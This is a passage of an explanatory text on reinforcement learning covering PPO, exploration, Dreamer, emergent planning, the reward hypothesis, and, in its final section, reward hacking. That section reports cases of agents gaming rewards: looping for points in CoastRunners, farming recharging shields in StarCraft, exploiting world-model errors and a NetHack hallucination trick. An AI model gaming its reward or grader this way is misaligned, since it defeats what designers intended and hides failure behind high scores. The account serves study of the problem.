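The best-known method of this kind is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle in which the agent plays for a while, then the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action and adjusts the policy several times using the same batch of play. Reusing a batch reduces the amount of play needed, but with the plain policy gradient it often changes the policy far too much. PPO therefore divides each action's new probability by its old one and, at a typical setting, removes the incentive to push the ratio above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. For example, if the agent took a good action with 50% probability, PPO gives no incentive to raise that probability above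 60% using the same batch. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with this limit but −0.39 with no limit, because on one task the agents trained without a limit ended up much worse than random.

### A flag the agent never reaches

If the agent never reaches the flag, Q-learning computes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0 at every step. REINFORCE multiplies each change by a return of 0, and a baseline does not help because the usual return is also 0. Neither method changes the policy, even after a million failures.

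This hardly matters on the five squares, because a coin-flipping agent reaches the flag after 20 steps on average. With the flag 100 squares away, it would need 10,100. Both numbers are manageable only because nothing in the level can kill the agent. When every mistake ends the attempt, as with the row of ten pits described earlier, the chance of succeeding by luck shrinks exponentially with the number of obstacles.

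An agent can also settle too early for a mediocre reward. Suppose the level has a side exit one step to the left of square 0, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. An agent that finds this exit before the flag raises its estimate for "left on square 0" to 0.5, while "right" is still at 0. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will keep using the side exit and never find the flag.

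A common remedy is to make the agent choose at random on some steps, say one in ten. The agent then gives up some reward to find out more, and it may not find much. Half of the random steps go right, so once its estimates favour left on every square, the agent goes right on only 5% of steps and reaches the flag in about one attempt in 138,000.

Designers have other ways to make an agent explore. PPO's objective can include an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent slightly for keeping its choice of actions spread out. A penalty of −1 per step also makes Q-learning explore if the table starts at 0. The estimate for each action the agent tries drops below 0 while the estimates for untried actions stay at 0, so an agent that picks the highest estimate keeps trying new actions. For Sonic, OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) offered recordings of people finishing the levels, so that an agent could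 start from random points in them and see areas it would rarely reach alone. Some researchers add a curiosity reward for unfamiliar situations, though agents have found ways to exploit that too.

### Playing Sonic without looking

Nichol and colleagues, who built the Sonic benchmark, also tried an algorithm that never uses the picture on the screen. They call it JERK, for Just Enough Retained Knowledge. It holds "right" for 100 timesteps (about seven seconds), jumping now and then. If the total reward has not risen by the end of that time, it goes left for 70 timesteps while jumping, before going right again. At the end of the episode, JERK cuts its list of button presses at the point where the total reward was highest and stores the list with that total.

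At first, JERK replays its best stored list in about a quarter of episodes and explores in the others. The share of replays grows steadily, and after three quarters of the training time JERK only replays. The benchmark randomly delays some button presses by a sixtieth of a second, so a list that worked once can fail the next time. JERK therefore keeps a running average of each list's reward.

Every algorithm got a million timesteps on each of 11 test levels, which OpenAI estimates is about 18 hours of play per level. The score is the average total reward per episode over that period, and the maximum is between 9,000 and 10,000. Four people practised on other levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour.

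| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 |
| JERK | 1,904 |
| Rainbow, an improved version of DQN | 2,749 |
| Rainbow, pretrained on other Sonic levels | 2,969 |
| PPO, pretrained on other Sonic levels | 3,128 |
| People | 7,438 |

JERK beat plain PPO on seven of the 11 levels, and on three of them it beat all four neural-network agents. On the first act of Lava Reef Zone, though, it scored only 267, lower than all four. Nichol and colleagues think it did better than PPO because of its perfect memory and its tailored exploration. JERK keeps the whole of a good attempt, while PPO keeps only a change in some probabilities. JERK's programmers tailored its exploration by adding the rule about going left, because they knew that the route in a Sonic level sometimes doubles back. So JERK has no explanation of the level, but its programmers did, and they put some of it into the routine.

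A list of button presses works on only one level, whereas a policy that responds to the screen can apply some of what it learned on one level to another. PPO, which trains such a policy, scored roughly twice as high after pretraining on the benchmark's other 47 levels.

These results are from 2018 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that an algorithm called Dreamer did better than specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The tasks included the ProcGen benchmark, a collection of games that includes a later version of CoinRun. Unlike the algorithms above, Dreamer learns to predict what its actions will do.

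### "Without knowing why"

The claim that an agent trained by reward learns to finish a level "without knowing why" could mean three different things: that the learning update uses no reasons, that the trained policy may hold no model of the level, or that the agent cannot represent reasons at all.

The updates in Q-learning, REINFORCE and PPO work without an explanation of why an action succeeded, as the examples show. A successful policy may also have no model of the level. JERK's stored list has none, and neither does a table with the word "right" in four cells. But a neural network trained by the same kind of update could contain much more than such a table.

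Some agents can represent reasons. Some learn to predict the consequences of their actions, and language models can reason in words about how a grader will score them.

Q-learning, REINFORCE and PPO are model-free, meaning they learn values or a policy directly from experience. A model-based algorithm uses a model of the environment, often a learned one, that predicts the next state and the reward for each action. For the five squares, the model would have entries such as "right on square 2 leads to square 3 and earns 0". The agent can calculate values from these entries without taking a step.

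Q-learning and model-based agents respond differently when a reward changes. Suppose the designer changes the flag's reward from 10 to −10, places a fully trained agent on square 3, and lets it step onto the flag once. With α = 0.5, Q-learning lowers "right on square 3" from 10 to 0 and leaves the rest of the table alone. Back on square 0, the agent still sets off to the right, because its estimates for moving right from squares 0, 1 and 2 are still 7.29, 8.1 and 9. The lower value has to spread backwards one step at a time, as the original reward did. A model-based agent changes one entry in its model, "right on square 3 earns −10", and recalculates. It then finds that no route to the flag is worth taking, although it has never walked from square 0 to a flag with a reward of −10.

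Psychologists use the same test on animals. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets, and then injected some of them to make them ill. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets, and the rats that had been made ill pressed it less from the start than the others did. They had never been ill after pressing a lever, so Adams and Dickinson concluded that they had combined two pieces of knowledge, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are to be avoided, though not every psychologist accepts this interpretation.

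A model can also greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. In one demonstration, a plain Q-learning agent needed about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route through a maze of 47 squares. An agent that also learned a model, and made 50 extra updates from the model's predictions for every real step, needed about three attempts.

### Dreamer and the diamonds

Dreamer consists of three neural networks. The world model compresses what the agent sees into a short internal description. It uses that description and a planned action to predict the next description, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. It can predict the next 45 frames from a maze when given five frames and a list of actions. The critic estimates values, and the actor chooses actions.

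The actor and the critic learn from sequences that the world model generates. Hafner and colleagues start each sequence from a situation in the agent's recorded experience and run it for 16 imagined steps, and the critic estimates the rewards after that. The actor's update is REINFORCE with a baseline, which multiplies the difference between the imagined return and the critic's value by the same log-probability term as before. The rule that changes the policy still uses no explanation of why an action worked, although the attempts it learns from come from a model of cause and effect. When Dreamer plays the real game, the actor picks each action without looking ahead.

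The best-known test was Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools in a world that is different every time. To get a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe. Making one takes iron and a furnace, which take a stone pickaxe, and so on back to cutting wood. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

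In Dreamer's version, the main reward was +1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, the first time the agent reached it in an episode. The earlier milestones matter because, with Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its value, and one 24,000 steps away keeps practically nothing. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would have had almost no incentive to cut down a tree.

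Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without recordings of human play or a series of graded lessons. It takes about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, according to Danijar Hafner in a news article reprinted by Scientific American (2025), while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which proposes a different design for the world model, points out that Dreamer solves the task only occasionally, possibly because it does not remember enough over long stretches.

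Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned the task without playing the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on a fixed set of recorded experience, and the agent practised inside its own world model. It was the first agent to get diamonds from recorded data alone. In the test, it worked from raw images with a mouse and keyboard, and a fixed series of prompts guided it through the subtasks. The motivation is that a half-trained robot learning by trial and error can do damage, so it would be useful for it to make its errors in a simulation it has learned.

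A world model can represent that an iron pickaxe makes diamonds obtainable and that a diamond brings a reward of +1. These facts explain why an action leads to reward, but not why the designer chose to reward diamonds. The model can predict the reward correctly without representing the designer's reason.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates what a model-free agent contains after training. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Sokoban is a popular test of planning because the player cannot pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a type of network called DRC, and its training algorithm included no instruction to plan or to learn a model.

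They first tested whether they could read concepts relevant to planning from the network's internal activity, then examined how plans form there. Because a network might contain a plan without using it, they also intervened on the plans and found that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The agent also did better when it had extra time to compute before moving, and this ability appeared during training at the same time as the plans. Its planning method strongly resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once, along several lines in parallel.

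Bush and colleagues describe this as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan. The evidence comes from one type of network in one puzzle game, so we can't tell from it how common such plans are. But it does mean we can't infer that a trained agent has no plans just because its training algorithm was model-free. Over many attempts, rewarding solved puzzles favoured whatever internal processes solved more of them, which in this case included looking ahead.

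## What a single reward number can and cannot express

The rewards for Sonic and Mario match their designers' goals imperfectly, and a better formula might fix that. A goal that no reward function could express would be a harder problem, but the standard view in reinforcement learning is that no such goals exist.

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be described as maximizing the expected sum over time of a scalar reward that the agent receives. A scalar is a single number rather than a list of numbers, which is called a vector.

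### The case for one number

A single reward number can express many kinds of goals. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is enough* that it can combine several objectives with weights, trade early benefits against later ones, and reflect a preference for or against risk. People can also supply the reward themselves, for instance with a thumbs up, to express goals that they recognise but cannot define. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, received 0 until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned new openings and a habit of playing safe when ahead, though nobody had rewarded either.

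Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it buried them, and some social skill to bluff about their location. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble might lead an agent to study tides, invent tools or found a pebble-collecting company. This hypothesis is separate from Sutton's, since the pebble reward could produce a very capable agent without expressing anything that anyone wants.

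A more direct argument for Sutton's hypothesis comes from decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, then a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose the outcomes are histories, meaning full records of what an agent observed and did. A designer can then reward the agent after every step with the resulting change in utility. These rewards telescope, as the shaping rewards did earlier, and add up to the utility of the whole history. So if someone's preferences satisfy the four axioms, a scalar reward can express their goal.

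However, the reward for a step may then depend on everything before it. Standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a preference between histories and between gambles on histories. They prove that a Markov reward captures this preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time.

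| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | The designer has no view on how a fast run compares with a slow one that collects every coin |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Fast beats rich, rich beats stylish, and stylish beats fast |
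| Independence | A preference for A over B survives if the same chance of C replaces part of each | The designer prefers A to B, but prefers B once each has a 50% chance of turning into C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | No extra coin is worth any risk of a corrupted save file, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, fixed for that step | The designer prefers a left turn after a left turn, and a right turn after a right turn |

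The five-square level satisfies the last axiom. From square 2, going straight to the flag has a return of 9, and going one step left first has a return of 7.29, a difference of 1.71. If the agent first has to step from square 1 to square 2, the returns are 8.1 and 6.56. The extra step reduces the difference to 1.54, which is 0.9 × 1.71, so it weakens the preference but cannot reverse it.

When all five axioms hold, the utility of a history has the form

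u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is the first step and h is the rest. This is the recursive formula for the return, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step.

Few people defend breaking transitivity, since circular preferences give no guidance. Completeness is more doubtful. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some values, such as justice and mercy, cannot be ranked against each other, which is different from being indifferent between them. A designer who was indifferent between the fast run and the rich one would prefer the fast run if it included one extra coin, so a designer who still couldn't choose was not indifferent.

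Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give an intuitive defence of independence in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They imagine that a coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it came up heads, the outcome is C whatever the designer picked. If it came up tails, the designer gets whichever of A or B they picked, so they should pick the better one.

Yet many people break this axiom in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. In a game version, policy A always collects 10 coins. Policy B collects 50 coins in 10% of attempts, 10 coins in 89% and none in 1%. With money in place of coins, many people choose the certainty of A. If the 89% chance of 10 coins that both policies share is removed, A collects 10 coins in 11% of attempts and B collects 50 in 10%. Many of the same people then switch to B, although no utility function produces both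 choices.

Bowling and colleagues respond to such evidence by distinguishing goals from behaviour. They argue that people may choose inconsistently while pursuing a consistent goal. This is a fair reply when the inconsistency is a mistake, but some people stand by both of their Allais choices even after someone shows them the conflict.

The continuity axiom rules out absolute priorities. Many supposedly absolute priorities have large but finite weights, since people who would never sell their lives still accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. The fifth axiom is the easiest to break with an ordinary goal. For example, whether it is good to hand over a parcel can depend on what somebody promised last week.

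### Always in the same direction

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do.

A level with two forks illustrates the problem. The agent turns left or right at each fork. Both branches of the first fork lead to the second, and both branches of the second lead to the exit. The state is the number of the fork. The designer accepts "left, left" and "right, right" and rejects "left, right" and "right, left". A Markov reward for this level consists of four numbers: L₁ and R₁ for the turns at the first fork, and L₂ and R₂ for the turns at the second.

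| Policy | Accepted? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | L₁ + γL₂ |
| Right, right | Yes | R₁ + γR₂ |
| Left, right | No | L₁ + γR₂ |
| Right, left | No | R₁ + γL₂ |

The returns of the two accepted policies add up to L₁ + R₁ + γ(L₂ + R₂), and so do the returns of the two rejected mixtures. The accepted policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both mixtures. If the designer picks rewards that give each accepted policy the highest return in the level, say 19, the mixtures' returns must also add up to 38. Neither can exceed 19, so both are 19, and all four policies are equally good under that reward function.

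In terms of the axioms, the designer's preference at the second fork reverses depending on the first turn, and no discount factor can reverse a preference. The problem is that both accepted policies pass through the same fork but need different rewards there. On an open row with the start in the middle, the two policies share no positions after the first step, so a reward for every step away from the start would produce the right behaviour.

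A second type of counterexample involves places the agent never reaches. Suppose the designer accepts only policies that would jump on square 7, but the agent never gets there. Two policies that differ only on that square produce identical histories, so they earn identical returns. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by defining goals as preferences about what happens. A designer who cares what an agent would do in an emergency that never occurs during training may find this definition too narrow.

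Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, no such reward existed for some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

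### Adding memory to the state

The two-fork task becomes easy if the state also records the first turn. The second fork then becomes two states, "second fork, came from the left" and "second fork, came from the right". The designer gives 10 for repeating the earlier turn and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, "left, left" and "right, right" both have a return of 9, and the mixtures have a return of 0. The reward is still one number, and it is now Markov. The repaired Sonic reward also becomes Markov once the state includes the furthest point reached.

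Adding memory to the state can make a history-dependent reward Markov whenever the necessary memory is finite. In 1996, *Rewarding Behaviors* gave an algorithm that converts a problem with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent one with Markov rewards. The reward machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues propose do the same with a small set of memory states and rules for moving between them. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) notes that the position in the game and the state of the machine together have the Markov property. A reward machine can record the last turn or whether the agent has the key, but it cannot check whether the agent has turned left exactly as often as right in a level of unlimited length, because the count could grow without end.

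Adding memory to the state also makes learning harder, because each extra fact multiplies the number of situations the agent has to learn about. Memory repairs only violations of the fifth axiom, so a longer record of the past doesn't help a designer who has Allais's preferences or holds two values that cannot be compared.

### One number or several

The best-known reply to Silver and colleagues came the same year, from researchers who train agents on several objectives at once. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that a reward should be a vector with a separate entry for each thing that matters, as in the version of Mario that returns five numbers. They concede that a scalar reward can produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language, but object that combining the objectives in advance with fixed weights prevents agents from reaching some good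 compromises.

Suppose one route through a level collects 10 coins and no gems, another collects 10 gems and no coins, and a third collects 4 of each. A designer who wants a balance prefers the third. But if the reward is a weighted sum of coins and gems, with weights that add up to 1, the third route always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced route the best.

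A different scalar reward does. The designer can withhold the reward until the exit and then make it equal to the smaller of the two totals, which gives 0, 0 and 4. The state has to include the totals so far, but the reward is still one number. The example therefore shows a limit of weighted sums, not of scalar rewards in general.

The same distinction explains why the two sides can seem to contradict each other about risk. Silver and colleagues say a scalar can represent risk-averse goals. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, claim to disprove the hypothesis, partly with risk-averse tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), their later paper, finds that most multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks cannot be expressed with a scalar Markov reward. That result covers only Markov rewards, while Silver and colleagues let the environment's signals depend on the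 whole history.

In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. The designer wants a high average total with little variation. If the agent always chooses 1, the total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, the total is always 1. When the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number.

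Goals that limit an average give the critics a stronger case. Suppose a designer wants an agent to collect as many coins as possible while dying in at most half of its attempts. A reckless policy averages 10 coins but dies in 80% of attempts, which breaks the limit, so the designer prefers a careful policy that collects 4 coins and never dies. If each policy is mixed half and half with a third that collects 2 coins and never dies, the reckless mixture dies in 40% of attempts, which is allowed, and averages 6 coins against 3 for the careful mixture. The designer now prefers the reckless mixture, and this reversal violates independence.

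The best mixture of the reckless and careful policies is reckless in 62.5% of attempts and averages 7.75 coins. No scalar reward makes that mixture score higher than all others, because a mixture's expected return is the weighted average of the two policies' returns. If the designer subtracted 7.5 coins for each death, both policies would have an expected return of 4, but so would every mixture of them, including those that break the limit.

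Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases, and expect the general solution to come from maximising a scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the scalar is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. They add that an agent that has learned about coins and deaths separately can adapt quickly when the designer's priorities change, and that people can inspect the trade-off it made. They also compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all resources to make paperclips. That is a serious worry about maximising a badly chosen reward, but it has no bearing on whether a better scalar exists.

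Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take a middle position on the reward hypothesis in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They call it the third dogma but add that it hardly deserves the name, given how much useful research it started. They advise remembering that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five axioms, and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, adapt the argument to living things rather than contest the hypothesis on its own terms. They accept that a single reward can represent many drives, because a formula can combine hunger and thirst, and the state can include how hungry the animal is. But they argue that bodily needs work like the limit on deaths, so an animal that gathers food within a fixed limit on risk violates independence. They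 also argue that evolution violates completeness, since nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. Vamplew and colleagues, who also criticise the hypothesis, instead describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness. The grasshopper argument may show only that evolution has no goal in the relevant sense, in which case it would not apply to a designer's goals.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences behind it to the sentence's meaning. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. On this view, potential-based shaping rewords a goal while keeping the best behaviour the same. The comparison also explains why researchers keep using Markov rewards despite their limits, because algorithms can calculate values from them step by step. Strict priorities,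 where one objective always comes before another, can express more but do not allow that calculation.

Richer languages for specifying goals also have limits. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them. Reward machines and linear temporal logic, which builds formulas from operators such as "always" and "eventually", can each express tasks that the other cannot. The most expressive languages can express everything that the less expressive ones below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current method can, in general, optimise the objectives written in them.

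### Whether a reward exists and whether anyone can write it

All these results concern whether a suitable reward exists, not whether a designer can find it and write it down. Vamplew and colleagues argue, for example, that even if a single number for "survival" accounted for everything a squirrel does, that would not help anyone build a reward that makes a machine behave like one.

Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that produces a suitable Markov reward for a task or determines that none exists. But it needs a complete model of the environment and an exact statement of the task, such as a list of the acceptable policies. The five-square level has only 16 deterministic policies, so a designer could go through them all, but nobody could do this for Sonic. A reward found for one level also may not work in another, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments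 but no single reward that works in all of them.

They also tried the algorithm on a textbook grid with a goal and a patch of fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. The algorithm produced a reward that expressed this task exactly, and Q-learning trained on it soon matched one of the two policies. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire did not express the task exactly, and Q-learning trained on it settled on slightly different behaviour.

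Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume that a true reward function exists and captures what the designer wants, but is too complex to write out. The agent therefore maximises an approximation, and they measure how many bits of information about the true reward it contains. A designer who builds the approximation from people's choices between pairs of outcomes must collect at least that many bits of data. They argue that, for a very capable agent in a complex environment, a safe approximation would take more bits than any designer could practically supply.

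## Agents that raise the reward and miss the point of the game

Osei's cleaning robot finished training with a nearly perfect score but no dirt in the bin. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that misses the intended goal. It is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's underside. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised its underside without stacking it on the blue block.

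An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. This excludes an agent that learns nothing, because its reward is low, and an agent that does what the designer wanted by odd methods. Since the reward is high whether an agent achieves the goal or hacks the reward, nobody can recognise reward hacking from the reward alone. Someone has to watch the agent or measure the goal separately.

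### A coin that comes back

Adding one coin to the five-square level is enough to produce the problem. A designer who worries that the flag is too far away might put a coin worth 1 on square 1 to encourage the agent. The coin reappears whenever the agent leaves the square.

The agent can now collect the coin once and walk on to the flag. Its rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 1 + 10γ³. Or it can step back and forth between squares 0 and 1 forever. Its rewards are then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so its return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − γ²).

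| γ | Collect the coin once, then finish | Circle for ever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | Finish |
| 0.9 | 8.29 | 5.26 | Finish |
| 0.95 | 9.57 | 10.26 | Circle |
| 0.99 | 10.70 | 50.25 | Circle |
| 0.999 | 10.97 | 500.25 | Circle |

The discount factor γ determines whether the agent should finish or keep collecting coins. Suppose the agent has just taken the coin and stands on square 1. Going straight to the flag is worth 10γ². Another trip to square 0 and back earns one more coin but delays the flag by two steps. With γ = 0.9, the delay cuts the flag's value from 8.1 to 6.56, a loss of 1.54, while the coin adds only 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the loss is only about 0.2 and the coin adds 0.99. The agent faces the same choice every time it returns to square 1, so if one extra trip is worth making, every later one is too, and the best policy is never to take, say, five coins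 and then finish.

The two policies tie when 10γ(1 − γ²) = 1, at γ ≈ 0.946. They also tie at γ ≈ 0.101, below which the agent discounts the future so heavily that the flag hardly counts, and it circles again. With γ = 0.99, even an agent on square 3, one step from the flag, does best to turn round, because going back to circle is worth 49.75 and reaching the flag is worth 10.

Which part did the designer get wrong? The reward is one candidate, since a coin worth 0.19 would do no harm at γ = 0.99, and neither would a coin worth 1 if the flag were worth 51. But the level is another. If the coin took ten steps to reappear instead of two, circling would return 10.46 and finishing would win again. Or the designer could lower the discount factor, although the backwards stretch in Labyrinth Zone was a reason to raise it. The outcome depends on all three together, and no one can predict it by reading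 the reward function. (A potential-based hint in place of the coin would have avoided the problem.)

In practice, an agent may circle even when finishing is better. An agent that moves at random often finds the coin on its first step, so, as with the side exit, it can settle on the coin before it has seen the flag.

### Scores that stood in badly for the goal

CoastRunners is a computer game about a boat race in which players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) used the score as the reward, on the assumption that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other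 boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

This is the same problem as the reappearing coin, but in a commercial game. Anyone who compared only the scores would have concluded that the agent was better at the game than people. OpenAI did not report a fix for CoastRunners but suggested several remedies. Agents could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. People could judge some of the attempts, and the researchers thought that even a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish, though it might also infer that driving off the road matters little.

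OpenAI ran into the same problem repeatedly while preparing more than 1,000 console games for training. *Gym Retro* (2018) describes two cases, Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, in which the reward was the increase in the game's score and the characters got stuck in endless loops that raised the score quickly. It reports "numerous" games like this but doesn't give a total or explain how to repair them.

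*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Two small armies fight, and a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields, which sounds close to the goal of winning. But the units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that recharge. The agents repeatedly damaged these shields and let them recover instead of finishing the enemies off. The designers later closed this loophole.

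Rewards for exploration can fail in a similar way. Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of Pokémon Red, where the game's real achievements are many thousands of button presses apart, so he rewarded it for seeing new screens. The program stored shrunken screen images and gave a reward whenever the current one was different enough from all of them. The agent soon left its starting room, but then it stopped in one part of the first town. Whidden found that the animated water, flowers and people walking about there kept producing slightly new images, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying than by travelling. He raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

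### Camping in NetHack

NetHack is a very hard dungeon game from 1987. A player wins by going down through about 50 levels, fetching an amulet and returning to the surface. A 2021 competition for AI players ranked entries first by how often they won and then by their median score. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

The environment gave players different starting characters, some much weaker than others. To raise its median score, an entry has to do better with its below-average characters, and one very high score with a strong character hardly helps. So some entries stayed near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous, and some ended the game once they had passed a certain score. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues found this by analysing up to 12,288 recorded games for each of the eight finalists, including how often each dungeon level appeared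 (*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, 2022). They also found many deaths from starvation, probably in part because characters that do not explore run out of food.

The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, only a little better than a beginner's. Human games that end in victory average 6.98 million. To fix the scoring, Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions might give credit for specific achievements on the way to the amulet.

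Dharna and colleagues are only partly right to describe this as a case of agents that learned to camp on the early levels and kill monsters. The three best entries were hand-written programs that had learned nothing, and Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to the top levels as intentional. The best entry with a neural network also seems to have kept to the first level, but its programmers had written the rules that determined when it explored. So in this competition the teams did much of the gaming. They had the same incentive as a trained agent, although they knew the point of the game.

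### Gaps in the game

In other cases the reward was reasonable, but the game's code let agents earn it in a way the designers had not expected. The usual fix is to change the environment rather than the reward.

In Sonic, the agent is rewarded for moving right. OpenAI reported that an agent trained with PPO had discovered how to slip through the walls of a level, which let it get further right and score higher. The announcement did not describe a fix.

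Agents also exploited a gap in the StarCraft benchmark. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about experiments without the extra rewards for damage, in which the rewards went up and the team believed that its agents were learning to fight. When the team watched some battles, it found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought competently, which raised the reward. The team changed the code at the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. It could instead have penalised the agents for leaving, and Dharna and colleagues point out that the case would then have counted as a flaw in the reward. The distinction between the two kinds of failure therefore depends partly on which fix the developers choose.

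Fixing one exploit may expose another. Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it endlessly, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were not on the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp out through the wall at a certain angle, putting it out of the seekers' reach.

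When an agent practises inside a learned world model, as Dreamer does, it may be able to exploit any error in the model to raise its reward. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a model of the shooting game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, and even made fireballs vanish as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that a policy of this kind looks good in the model but fails in the game, usually because it leads to situations that the model predicts wrongly.

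In the game NetHack, Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) set their agent the task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, far more often than earlier ones, but the researchers found that it spent its games on the first level looking for a monster called a yellow mould. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and this counted as success because the reward code only checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. Earlier algorithms had used the same code without finding the trick, so the flaw had gone unnoticed. The researchers suspected that their algorithm found it because it explored better.

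### A program that paused Tetris

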